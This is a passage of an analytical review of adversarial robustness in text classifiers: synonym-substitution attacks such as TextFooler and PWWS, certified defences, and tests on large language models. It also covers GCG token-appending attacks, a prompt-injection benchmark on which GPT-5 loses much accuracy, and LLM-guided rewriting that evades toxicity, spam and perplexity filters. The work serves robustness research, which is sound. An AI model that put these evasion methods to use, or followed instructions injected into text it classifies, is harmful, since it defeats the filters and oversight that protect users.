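If the encoding replaces "film" and "picture" with "movie", then "I like this film" and "I like this picture" both reach the classifier as "I like this movie". The classifier trains on encoded reviews in the usual way and needs no extra data.

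In *S-GBT*'s comparison, the encoder raised the share of correct CNN labels that survived PWWS from 0.6% to 62.2%, but lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89.7% to 87.6%. The remaining errors can occur because some synonyms get different codes. Suppose "decent" gets its code from "good", and "passable" gets its code from "average". Replacing "decent" with "passable" then changes the CNN's input, even if the two words are close neighbours. PWWS also takes its substitutes from WordNet, which may list pairs that the encoder never grouped.

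Merging all neighbouring groups would remove the gaps between them, but it would also destroy the distinctions the classifier needs. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single group, which included "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible".

### Averaging over random substitutions

Wang and Wang make the input unpredictable instead. During training, their encoder replaces randomly selected words in each review with random synonyms, making a new selection each time the review comes up. It does the same to every review the finished classifier receives, so if an attacker inserts "wearisome", the classifier may receive "tedious" or another synonym.

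| Classifier on IMDB | Under PWWS: undefended, defended | Unedited reviews: undefended, defended |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 26.3%, 82.2% | 88.8%, 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 27.3%, 79.3% | 89.5%, 86.5% |
| CNN | 13.5%, 81.2% | 87.6%, 87.8% |

Hauser and colleagues reduce the role of luck by combining results from several random versions of a text. They make eight copies and, in each, replace 40% of the words other than stop words with random neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings. They then add up the classifier's raw outputs for each label across the copies and choose the label with the higher total.

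| BERT classifier | TextFooler's success, Yelp | Unedited texts, Yelp | TextFooler's success, AG News | Unedited texts, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.47% | 97.31% | 84.99% | 94.57% |
| With augmentation | 29.79% | 97.10% | 52.37% | 94.82% |
| With augmentation and averaging | 4.37% | 96.59% | 3.93% | 93.84% |

Averaging works best on a classifier that has been trained on such substitutions. Without this augmentation, averaging cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 10.3%, but accuracy on unedited news fell to 87.9%. The number of copies matters less. On Yelp, four copies restored the correct label for 83.9% of the edits that had fooled the augmented classifier, and 32 copies restored it for 86.3%.

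Random swaps replace some of the attacker's words, mostly with words that weren't chosen to fool the classifier. This is probably often enough to restore the original label, because TextFooler's edits push a review just past the classifier's decision boundary.

### Does the attack face the whole defence?

The 4.37% on Yelp does not measure how well TextFooler would do against the system with averaging switched on. Hauser and colleagues attacked the classifier without averaging, collected the edits that fooled it, and only then averaged over random versions of those edits. A real attacker would query the system with averaging on and could keep searching until its final answer changed. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the attack to remain difficult, because random answers are a poor guide to which words to replace. They did not test this.

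Wang and Wang attacked the defended classifier, but each query returned a score for a new random version of the text. PWWS uses those scores to compare synonyms, so a harmful swap could look harmless if the encoder happened to undo it. An attacker who knew about the encoder could submit each candidate 20 times and average the scores, which would cut the random error by a factor of about 4.5. Wang and Wang used standard attacks without this step, so part of the 82.2% may be due to noisy scores rather than a sturdier classifier.

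Synonym encoding has no such randomness, so the same text always got the same score when Wang and colleagues attacked their classifiers with the encoder in place. An attacker who knew the codes could skip swaps that have no effect. This would save queries and might improve the search, but it would not make any new swap effective.

With adversarial training, the attacker can query the retrained classifier directly, so the test can't leave out an extra step. The risk is that researchers test with the same attack they used in training, as in the experiment with HotFlip and typing errors. Because nobody can test every possible attack, some researchers try to prove that none can succeed.

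### Bounding every version at once

A certificate is a proof that no combination of substitutions from a given table can change a particular review's label. Jia et al. and Huang et al. both used interval bound propagation, which obtains a certificate by calculating a range that contains every output those substitutions could produce.

The two-word review "clumsy plot" can illustrate the calculation. In this example, an attacker may replace "clumsy" with "awkward" or "inept", and "plot" with "storyline". Each word has a vector of two invented numbers.

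| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| clumsy | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| awkward | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| inept | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| plot | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| storyline | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The classifier adds the two word vectors to get s₁ and s₂. A linear layer then computes the log-odds of the negative label, which is the correct one:

z = 2s₁ − s₂ − 0.4

For "clumsy plot", s₁ is 1.1 and s₂ is 0.5, so z is 1.3 and the classifier gives the negative label a score of 79%. Computing the certificate takes four steps.

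1. **Bound each word.** Take the lowest and highest value of each number over the word and its substitutes. The first position gives the intervals [0.6, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.5], and the second gives [0.1, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.3].
2. **Add the intervals.** s₁ lies in [0.7, 1.1] and s₂ in [0.4, 0.8].
3. **Carry them through the linear layer.** The weight of s₁ is positive, so z is lowest when s₁ is smallest. The weight of s₂ is negative, so z is lowest when s₂ is largest. The lower bound is 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.2.
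4. **Check the sign.** The bound is above zero, so no permitted version can receive a positive label.

Six versions are few enough to check directly, and the lowest real value is 0.5, for "awkward storyline". The bound of 0.2 is lower because it combines the first number of "awkward" with the second number of "inept", although no permitted word has both. If the constant were −0.7 instead of −0.4, the lowest real value would be 0.2 but the bound would be −0.1, so the method would fail to prove that the classifier is safe even though it is.

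In a larger network, the method repeats this procedure layer by layer. If a function never decreases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. An LSTM also multiplies numbers together, so for each multiplication the method calculates all four products of the endpoints and keeps the lowest and highest. The whole process takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions, however many versions the review has.

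Each layer can make the intervals wider than necessary, which is a problem for deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no certified accuracy for this method with BERT, because the intervals become too wide to be useful.

### Training for the certificate

Ordinary classifiers almost never get a certificate, even for reviews that no known attack can flip. Jia and colleagues therefore trained theirs to keep the bounds tight, by minimising

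(1 − κ) × L + κ × L_worst

where L is the loss on the original review, L_worst is the highest loss that the intervals allow, and κ sets the balance between them. They started with narrow intervals around the original words and widened them gradually. Using the full intervals from the start lowered the CNN's certified accuracy by five points.

The test used 1,000 IMDB reviews, and the attack was a version of the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. The augmented training set had four randomly altered versions of each review.

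| Classifier | Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN | With random versions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN | With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | Normal | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | With random versions | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | With interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The share of reviews that a classifier gets right in every permitted version lies between the two columns, because an attack can miss errors and the bounds can be too pessimistic. For the CNN trained with interval bounds, the columns differ by less than one percentage point. For the CNN trained with random versions, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds to compute, while the attack took more than three hours.

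Training with bounds also changed how the CNN failed. The genetic attack either flipped a label by changing a couple of words or did not flip it at all, so it could no longer succeed by adding up many small shifts. Most remaining errors were on reviews where the classifier had been unsure before the attack. It had originally given the correct label a score above 70% in only 14% of these errors, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN.

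Huang and colleagues tested certified training on shorter texts and limited the number of swaps. With up to three synonym swaps per SST sentence, their network classified every version correctly for 76.5% of the sentences, compared with 74.6% after adversarial training and 69.8% after normal training. Its accuracy on unedited sentences was 81.7%, compared with 85.0% after adversarial training and 84.8% after normal training. When attackers have few options, then, certified training scored about two points higher than adversarial training on edited sentences and about three points lower on unedited ones.

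Huang and colleagues did not test their method on IMDB, but Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) did in *SAFER*. With a CNN, they measured a certified accuracy of 78.74% for Huang's method and 79.74% for Jia's. The figure for Jia's method is higher than the 74.2% in its original paper, probably because Ye and colleagues used a different synonym table.

### What the guarantee costs on ordinary reviews

The CNN of Jia and colleagues classified 89% of unedited reviews correctly after normal training and 81% after training with bounds. The version trained with bounds classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, less than the normally trained version achieved on new reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

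Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many reviews are attacks. The normal CNN is eight points more accurate when none are, while the CNN trained with bounds is about 67 points more accurate when all are. The two make the same number of errors when about 11% of reviews come from an attacker as capable as the genetic algorithm. Below that share, the defence causes more errors than it prevents, though an operator may still accept this if the attacked reviews matter more than the others.

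### Certificates from a random vote

Ye and colleagues' method, randomised smoothing, classifies many random versions of a review and outputs the most common label. It needs only the labels that a classifier returns, so it also works with BERT.

The method uses two sets for each word. The synonym set contains the words an attacker may insert, which are those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original in adjusted word vectors. The defender draws at random from the perturbation set, which holds up to 100 of the closest words connected to the original by a chain of synonyms.

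If an attacker replaces "clumsy" with "awkward", the defender draws from the perturbation set of "awkward" instead. The two sets share most of their words, so the random versions are mostly the same as before and the vote can't change much. For each word *x*, let *q*ₓ be the smallest share of its perturbation set that also belongs to the set of one of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

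Q = 1 − (the product of *q*ₓ over all words in the review)

Let *g*₁ be the share of the vote for the correct label and *g*₂ the share for the runner-up. An attack can lower *g*₁ by at most Q and raise *g*₂ by at most Q, so the review gets a certificate if

*g*₁ − *g*₂ − 2Q > 0

Suppose the overlaps for "clumsy" and "plot" are 0.95 and 0.90. Then Q is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. A vote of 80% to 20% gives 0.60 − 2 × 0.145 = 0.31, which is enough for a certificate, but a vote of 60% to 40% gives 0.20 − 2 × 0.145 = −0.09, which is not.

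In a long review, even slight differences between the sets add up. If 69 words each have an overlap of 0.99, Q exceeds 0.5, and the review can't be certified even if the vote is unanimous. The method works on full reviews because many overlaps are exactly 1. If a chain of synonyms contains fewer than 100 words, all the words in it have the same perturbation set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the vote.

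The size limit on the perturbation sets therefore controls the balance between robustness and accuracy. Ye and colleagues varied this limit for a CNN on IMDB.

| Largest perturbation set | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 words | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

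Larger sets overlap more, but they also contain words further from the original in meaning. With sets of 1,000 words, the random versions have lost so much of the review that the classifier is often wrong even without an attack.

With BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.35%. An undefended BERT correctly classified 91% of unedited reviews and 20.1% of those attacked by TextFooler. The guarantee is statistical, because the defender estimates the vote from a sample and accepts a small chance of error, such as 1%. It also applies only to the vote, so the defender has to classify many versions of every review.

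A later paper, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, reports that SAFER gained robustness only by letting accuracy on unedited texts fall from 96% to 82%, because its chains of synonyms connect many unrelated words. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews, about seven points more than the next best method in its tests. Ye and colleagues had reported a much higher 87.35%, so certified accuracies from different set-ups don't give a reliable ranking of methods.

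### Limiting slope and curvature

*S-GBT*, published in 2026, limits how quickly a classifier's output can change as its word vectors change. Let M_j be an upper limit on the slope of an output F in input coordinate *j*, and T_jk a limit on how fast that slope changes with coordinate *k*. If the swaps shift the coordinates by amounts δ, then

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

During training, the method adds penalties for large values of M and T to the usual loss. GBM, an earlier method from 2025, penalises only M.

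The second sum is positive, so adding it only loosens the bound. M is defined as a limit on the slope everywhere in the input region, so the first sum alone bounds the change between any two points whose connecting line stays in that region. Any benefit from limiting curvature must come from its effect on training. For the LSTM, the researchers compute the limits for only the last cell in each direction, so the bounds do not cover the whole network.

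The paper's figures measure how many labels stayed the same under three attacks, although it calls them "certified robust accuracy". They count only reviews that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so they can exceed its ordinary accuracy. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, and estimates the share of all IMDB reviews that the classifier still labels correctly under PWWS.

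| Classifier | Method | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Correct labels that survive PWWS | Correct under attack, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 68.8% |
| CNN | S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | GBM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | S-GBT | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% |

If the paper measured both methods in the same way, the new one improves the LSTM but not the CNN. An undefended CNN is right on 89.7% of unedited reviews, so S-GBT lowers its accuracy on them by about ten points, and the higher survival rate doesn't make up for that loss. The same holds under the genetic and particle swarm attacks. The headline gain of 23.4 points comes from a different task, sorting Yahoo questions by topic, where the CNN's accuracy on unedited texts fell from 72.6% to 63.3%.

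### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the substitutes in its table. In the two-word example, suppose that "ungainly" has the vector (0.4, 0.6) and is missing from the list for "clumsy". The log-odds for "ungainly plot" are 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.1, so one reasonable synonym flips a label that the calculation had certified. Attackers who take words from WordNet or a masked language model aren't limited to the defender's table. According to *S-GBT*, it is often unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

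The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, which inspired the table, can still produce substitutions outside it, because it may replace the same word several times and so reach a neighbour of a neighbour. Jia and colleagues ruled this out by defining all substitutes in relation to the original review. A table that is too broad causes the opposite problem, because the certificate then covers changes that should alter the label. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem with images.

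None of these guarantees covers insertions, deletions or paraphrases. An inserted word adds a whole vector to the sum, and the intervals in the calculation don't allow for it. A paraphrase may share no words with the original, as when "clumsy plot" becomes "the story stumbles along". Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to later work.

Ye and colleagues mention that adding an "unknown word" symbol to every synonym set would be a simple way to cover unlisted words, but they call the idea naive. It can't work without a limit on how many words the attacker may change. Otherwise, the attacker could turn a positive and a negative review of the same length into the same string of unknown-word symbols, and no classifier could label both correctly.

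## Are large language models harder to fool with changed words?

Some large language models resisted synonym swaps much better than BERT. In a 2024 test on IMDB, an attack flipped 13.0% of the labels that a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama model had gotten right, whereas TextFooler had flipped 85.0% of BERT's. But the two figures come from different attacks, and that Llama model dates from 2023. A limited search in October 2026 found no published test of synonym substitution on a frontier model released that year, and results for older models can't show how well a new one would resist it.

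Researchers use large language models in these experiments in three ways. They can fine-tune one on labelled reviews, which makes it a classifier like BERT but usually larger. They can prompt one, without fine-tuning it, to say whether a review is positive or negative. They can also have one write the altered text meant to fool a classifier.

### Models fine-tuned on reviews

The 13.0% comes from *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which Yang, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Google's T5 (2019) and two model families from Meta, OPT (2022) and the first Llama (2023). T5 has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer, while OPT and Llama have only a decoder. The researchers gave each model a review with a question about its sentiment and trained it to write the label as its answer.

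The attack is white-box. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors, which shows which words matter most and in which direction the text's vector would have to move to raise the loss. For an influential word, it collects replacements with similar vectors and tries each in the text. If v is the gradient and r_j is the shift that candidate *j* causes, the attack keeps the candidate with the largest value of

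|r_j · v| / ‖v‖

It then moves on to another word, for a set number of rounds. The rule as printed uses an absolute value, which ignores the direction of the change, so it could choose a word that makes the model more certain of the correct label.

The table shows some of the results on IMDB.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
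| T5 | 60 million | 84.8% | 12.6% | 84.9% | 9.3% |
| T5 | 3 billion | 91.5% | 32.6% | 64.4% | 14.1% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 91.2% | 31.0% | 66.0% | 13.3% |
| OPT | 125 million | 86.2% | 66.4% | 23.0% | 3.7% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 92.3% | 75.2% | 18.6% | 4.2% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 94.8% | 82.0% | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 94.7% | 82.4% | 13.0% | 8.8% |

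The row for the largest T5 is unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, the same figures are listed for Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training on instructions, and the ordinary T5 has a success rate of 47.5%.

Within the OPT family, the attack flipped 23.0% of the smaller model's correct labels and 15.0% for a model about a hundred times larger, an improvement of roughly four points for each tenfold increase in size. The trend was less regular on the single sentences of SST-2, where the attack's success rate against OPT fell from 15.9% at 125 million parameters to 10.4% at 6.7 billion, then rose to 18.5% at 13 billion. T5 did worst on SST-2 at a medium size, 770 million parameters, where the attack's success rate was 94.0%.

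Model family mattered much more than size. The smallest OPT has about as many parameters as BERT, yet word substitutions flipped far fewer of its labels than those of a T5 with 88 times as many parameters. Accuracy on unedited reviews would not have predicted this, since OPT with 2.7 billion parameters (92.0%) and the largest T5 (91.2%) were about equally accurate. That accuracy also differs little between older and newer models. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports that GPT-2, from 2019, classified 94% of IMDB reviews correctly and Llama 3, from 2024, classified 92%.

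Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models resist synonym swaps better than models with an encoder and a decoder. But their attack may instead be worse at finding damaging swaps for decoder-only models. One of their experiments supports this for small models. OPT normally picks its answer from its whole vocabulary. When they gave it an output layer with only the two labels, the attack's success rate rose from 23.0% to 31.5% at 125 million parameters and from 19.2% to 27.4% at 350 million. They attribute the rise to the attack finding its direction more easily through such a layer. For OPT models with more than a billion parameters, the new layer changed the success rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

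The share of changed words is also inconclusive. The edits that fooled the smallest OPT changed about 8 words in a review of average length, compared with about 29 for the largest T5. The attack may have succeeded only on reviews that needed few changes, as TextFooler did when it had few queries. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, warn that models can look more robust than they are when the attacker can try only a few candidate texts. They studied models that rank search results or rate chatbot answers, and allowed up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates, or about 131,000 per attack. Running TextFooler against BERT and the smallest OPT, both fine-tuned on the same reviews, would show whether the gap between them comes from the models or from the attack.

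Techniques that reduce the computing resources needed to train or run large models did not noticeably weaken them. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, changed the attack's success rate by less than half a percentage point in the three models that Yang and colleagues compared. Storing the weights with 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 changed it by at most two points. Training on instructions usually made models easier to fool. The attack flipped 74.9% of the labels of Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, compared with 64.4% for the ordinary T5, though at 220 million parameters Flan-T5 did better. The researchers suspect that Flan-T5 had already learned from data similar to IMDB, which made the words that most influenced its labels easier to find.

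None of the study's four measures tests whether the edited reviews keep their meaning. In the printed example for T5, a restaurant review, "Fried pickles were good" became "Fried marinated were good", and "messed up 2 orders" became "eventhough up 2 orders". If many edits look like this, even Llama's low success rates include some texts that readers would reject.

### Attacks that add tokens instead of swapping words

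In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of model sizes, again with IMDB among the tasks. They fine-tuned Pythia models (2023) from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models (2024) from 0.5 to 14 billion. Their attacks leave the review's words unchanged and append tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. One attack adds ten random tokens and redraws them until the label flips or it reaches its limit on attempts. Another, GCG, uses gradients to improve its ten tokens step by step. The third, BEAST, builds a string of 25 tokens without the target model's gradients.

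On IMDB, GCG flipped almost 100% of the smallest Pythia model's labels and fewer than 20% of the largest model's. The second figure is not comparable to the 13.0% for Llama under synonym attack, because a model could resist one attack and fail against the other. A synonym attack can insert only words close to the originals, whereas GCG can append any string, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. But a synonym attack can remove the words the classifier relies on, while an appended string has to outweigh all the criticism still in the review.

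Larger models were not more robust on every task. In spam detection, the GCG attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On an artificial task that compares the lengths of two words, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam detection. Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone does not guarantee robustness in models without safety training.

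The attacker's computing power had a steadier effect, since more rounds of search raised the success rate smoothly for models of all sizes. Defenders can also use computing power for adversarial training. A few rounds of this training lowered GCG's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total, because each round requires more.

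Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to flip 2% of a Pythia model's labels on the spam task after different amounts of adversarial training. When the defender doubles the computation used for training, the attacker needs more computation to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. This favours the attacker at every model size they tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, so the researchers suggest that the defender could gain the advantage if models keep growing. That is an extrapolation from one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters.

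Training against appended strings is also unlikely to protect a model against synonyms. On the spam task, large models trained against strings at the end of a message resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through it, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Synonym swaps can occur anywhere in the text and look nothing like GCG's strings, so they differ from the training attacks even more than strings at the beginning do.

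### Models that label a review on request

A large language model prompted to classify a review computes a probability for every token that could come next, rather than a score for each label. An attacker who can see these probabilities can turn them into prediction scores. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.54 as the next word and "positive" 0.06. Counting only these two labels, the score for "negative" is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 90%. TextFooler can then use such scores as it does against BERT. If a service returns only the written answer, the attacker sees just the predicted label, which is called hard-label access.

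*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) used such probabilities to attack three open models directly: Mistral-7B, from 2023, and Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024. The texts were 285 multiple-choice exam questions, not reviews. BAE, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT, lowered accuracy more than an attack that introduces typing errors, so these models evidently cope better with misspelt words than with different ones.

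Questions edited to fool one of the three models lowered the accuracy of the other two almost as much, with an average difference rarely above five percentage points. This could be because the edits changed the correct answers, rather than because the attack transfers well between models. BAE can easily replace a word with its antonym, and one changed word in an exam question can change the correct answer. All three models should then give a different answer from before, and the test would count each of those answers as an error.

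For sentiment, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, took the indirect route. They made synonym edits against a group of substitute models and submitted the results to other models, among them GPT-3.5 (2022), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). The tests of these three included reviews from Yelp. The attack tries to find edits that don't depend on the quirks of any one substitute. It measures the group's confidence in the correct label *y* for a text X as

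δ = Σ wₙ × [Mₙ(X, y) − the highest score Mₙ gives to any other label]

where Mₙ(X, y) is the score from substitute *n* and wₙ is that model's weight. If one substitute scores the correct label at 90% and another at 60%, their margins are 0.8 and 0.2. Equal weights of 0.5 give a confidence of 0.5, but weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.26. The attacker can't know which substitute most resembles the target, so the attack repeats the search with several very different sets of weights.

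For each set, the attack replaces more words than the limit allows, then restores the original words that matter least until the text is within the limit. This makes up for errors in the importance scores, which are measured by deleting words and therefore rely on text that no longer reads normally. From all the resulting versions, the attack selects those whose close variants also get low confidence, since a version that works only with one exact wording is less likely to fool another model.

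Liu, Zhang and colleagues report clearly higher success rates than earlier transfer attacks achieved. An attack counts as successful if any of the selected versions fools the target, so the rate also depends on how many versions the attacker submits. If each version had an independent 10% chance of fooling the target, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time.

A low success rate in a transfer test would not show that a model is robust. Most of the edits that Jin and colleagues made against a CNN did not fool BERT, but the edits that TextFooler made against BERT itself did. Similarly, a prompted model could classify reviews correctly after edits made for smaller classifiers, yet be fooled by edits made against it.

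Newer models are not always more robust to other kinds of attack. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tests prompt injection, in which the attacker inserts an instruction into the text the model is supposed to classify. The table shows accuracy on a sentiment task when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model | Released | Without the attack | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 93.0% | 47.5% |
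| GPT-4o | 2024 | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Mistral Large | 2024 | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2024 | 89.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2024 | 73.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-5 was the newest model and the most accurate on ordinary texts, but it lost the most accuracy under the attack. Even with worked examples in the prompt, its average accuracy under attack was still only 49.4%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o. A model that follows instructions well may also be more likely to follow one hidden in a review. Changing "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" adds no instruction, so these results don't show how GPT-5 would handle synonyms.

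### Does it help to reason before answering?

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it labels a review. It might list each criticism and each piece of praise, so that the label depends less on any one word. But it might also misread an odd synonym early on and base the rest of its reasoning on that mistake.

The available measurements are mixed, and they come from question answering. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) mainly examines models' stated confidence, but it also counts how many correct answers become wrong after an edit. On one set of questions for Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, one attack flipped 17.5% of the correct answers when the model answered immediately and 21.5% when it reasoned first. Another attack flipped 7.5% and 1.7%, respectively. Reasoning first helped against the second attack but may have done slight harm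 against the first.

Some of these answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the edits. A model that writes out its reasoning can answer the same question differently the second time, so a fair test would also repeat the unedited questions and count how often the answer changes. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that using more computation when answering reliably makes models more robust. It is still unknown whether this extends to film reviews with altered wording.

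### When a language model writes the edits

BAE already uses a language model, BERT, to propose replacements, but this 2018 model fills one gap at a time and has no information about what the writer meant. Singh and colleagues compared BAE with their genetic attack, GAversary, which takes its candidates from word vectors. When both attacked a BERT classifier using MR sentences, the average similarity between original and edited text was 0.85 for BAE and 0.84 for GAversary, although BAE changed about a third fewer words.

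The printed examples show why fewer changes did not preserve the meaning better. One sentence praises a film as a "powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". BAE replaced "powerful" with "short", which is grammatical but drops the praise. GAversary used "emphatic", which is closer in meaning, but it also replaced "dramatic" with "whopping". Singh and colleagues suggest that future work use newer language models to generate the replacement words.

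A large language model can rewrite a whole message and revise it in response to feedback. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) built such a system around GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024. The same model served as the prompted classifier and wrote the edits. In each round, one copy of the model explains the classifier's label, a second turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, a third follows them, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. The system repeats this until the label changes and the similarity is high enough, for up to eight rounds. It has access only to the classifier's labels, and it may restructure sentences as well as replace words.

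The tests covered spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, but not reviews. The table compares this system with PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typing errors, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text.

| Texts | Guided rewriting, Llama-3-70B | Guided rewriting, GPT-4o | PromptAttack, Llama-3-70B | PromptAttack, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
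| Spam by text message | 63.5% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fake news | 100.0% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sultana and colleagues take PromptAttack's failure as a sign that small changes do not easily mislead modern models. The failure does show that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B tolerate synonyms and typing errors that nobody has selected to fool them. But BERT also tolerated most synonyms at random positions, and still failed when TextFooler chose the positions. The table includes no comparable search limited to synonyms, so it does not show whether one would fool GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B.

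The explanations added little in most tests. A simpler version of the system leaves them out and tells the author only whether the last attempt fooled the classifier and was similar enough to the original. Against GPT-4o, the simpler version's success rate was within five percentage points of the full system's on four of the five sets of texts, but it fell to 25.3% on the fifth, text-message spam. It also cost less, about 1.5 cents per text with GPT-4o instead of 7.

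The rewritten texts are fluent, at least by an automatic measure called perplexity, which rises when a text contains words that a language model gives low probability. A clumsy synonym should therefore raise it. Sultana and colleagues tested a perplexity filter set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary texts, and it missed more than 95% of the rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o. Human readers might still find the rewrites odd, as they often did with the word substitutions that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested.

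It is much less certain whether the rewrites keep their meaning. The similarity scores come from a language model, Llama-3-70B, and were unreliable. It gave high scores to some rewrites from the simpler system that were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. The researchers also read the rewrites themselves and found that hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive, spam had lost its links and phone numbers, and some fake news had gained invented scenarios. A classifier that no longer labels a softened comment toxic may be right, so the success rates in the table include an unknown number of correct answers. A system told to disguise a negative film review could likewise just tone down the criticism.

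Sultana and colleagues also tested the successful rewrites on classifiers not used in the attack, including a 2023 BERT model for toxic comments. Between 68% and 100% of the rewrites fooled these classifiers too, far more than when Jin and colleagues passed edited reviews from one classifier to another. Fluent rewriting may exploit weaknesses that many classifiers share. But near-perfect transfer would also be expected if the rewrites removed the insult, because the correct label would then have changed and every competent classifier would change its answer.

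## What do the results imply for text classifiers in use?

The researchers who attacked BERT chose the reviews themselves, could see its scores and lost nothing when an edit failed. An attacker outside the laboratory needs a reason to want a text mislabelled, access to the classifier's scores or labels, and enough queries to search for an edit. The edited text must also still have the intended effect on readers. Few uses of sentiment classifiers meet all four conditions.

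### Three classifiers and their possible attackers

A website might run a classifier over film reviews and publish the share of positive ones. A studio that wants a higher share can post favourable reviews, so it gains nothing by disguising hostile ones. A critic has a stronger motive if the site shows positive reviews first, because a complaint classified as positive could reach the top of the page. But the critic probably sees only a label, and only after posting. A search that takes several hundred queries would require posting almost the same review several hundred times, which a moderator would probably notice. The edited text is the smallest obstacle, since readers usually still recognise the verdict even when the wording seems odd.

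A company might use the same kind of classifier to monitor customer feedback and alert staff when complaints increase. Customers who complain want the company to notice, so they have no reason to make a complaint look like praise. Employees whose work the messages describe may have a reason, but they don't write the messages, and anyone who can alter them can probably delete them. Outsiders can't see the classifier's scores unless the company rents it from a commercial provider, where an attacker can open an account and query what may be the same model.

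Ordinary differences in wording are more likely than an attack to cause errors in this monitor. Even randomly chosen synonyms lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB by about six percentage points.

A spammer has a motive to evade filters, because each message that gets through may earn money. But the spammer doesn't see the filter's scores and learns at most whether a message arrived. The provider can also block accounts that send many variants, and a filter may rely on evidence that no synonym can change, such as the sender's address. The message still has to persuade its reader, so clumsy wording may get fewer replies.

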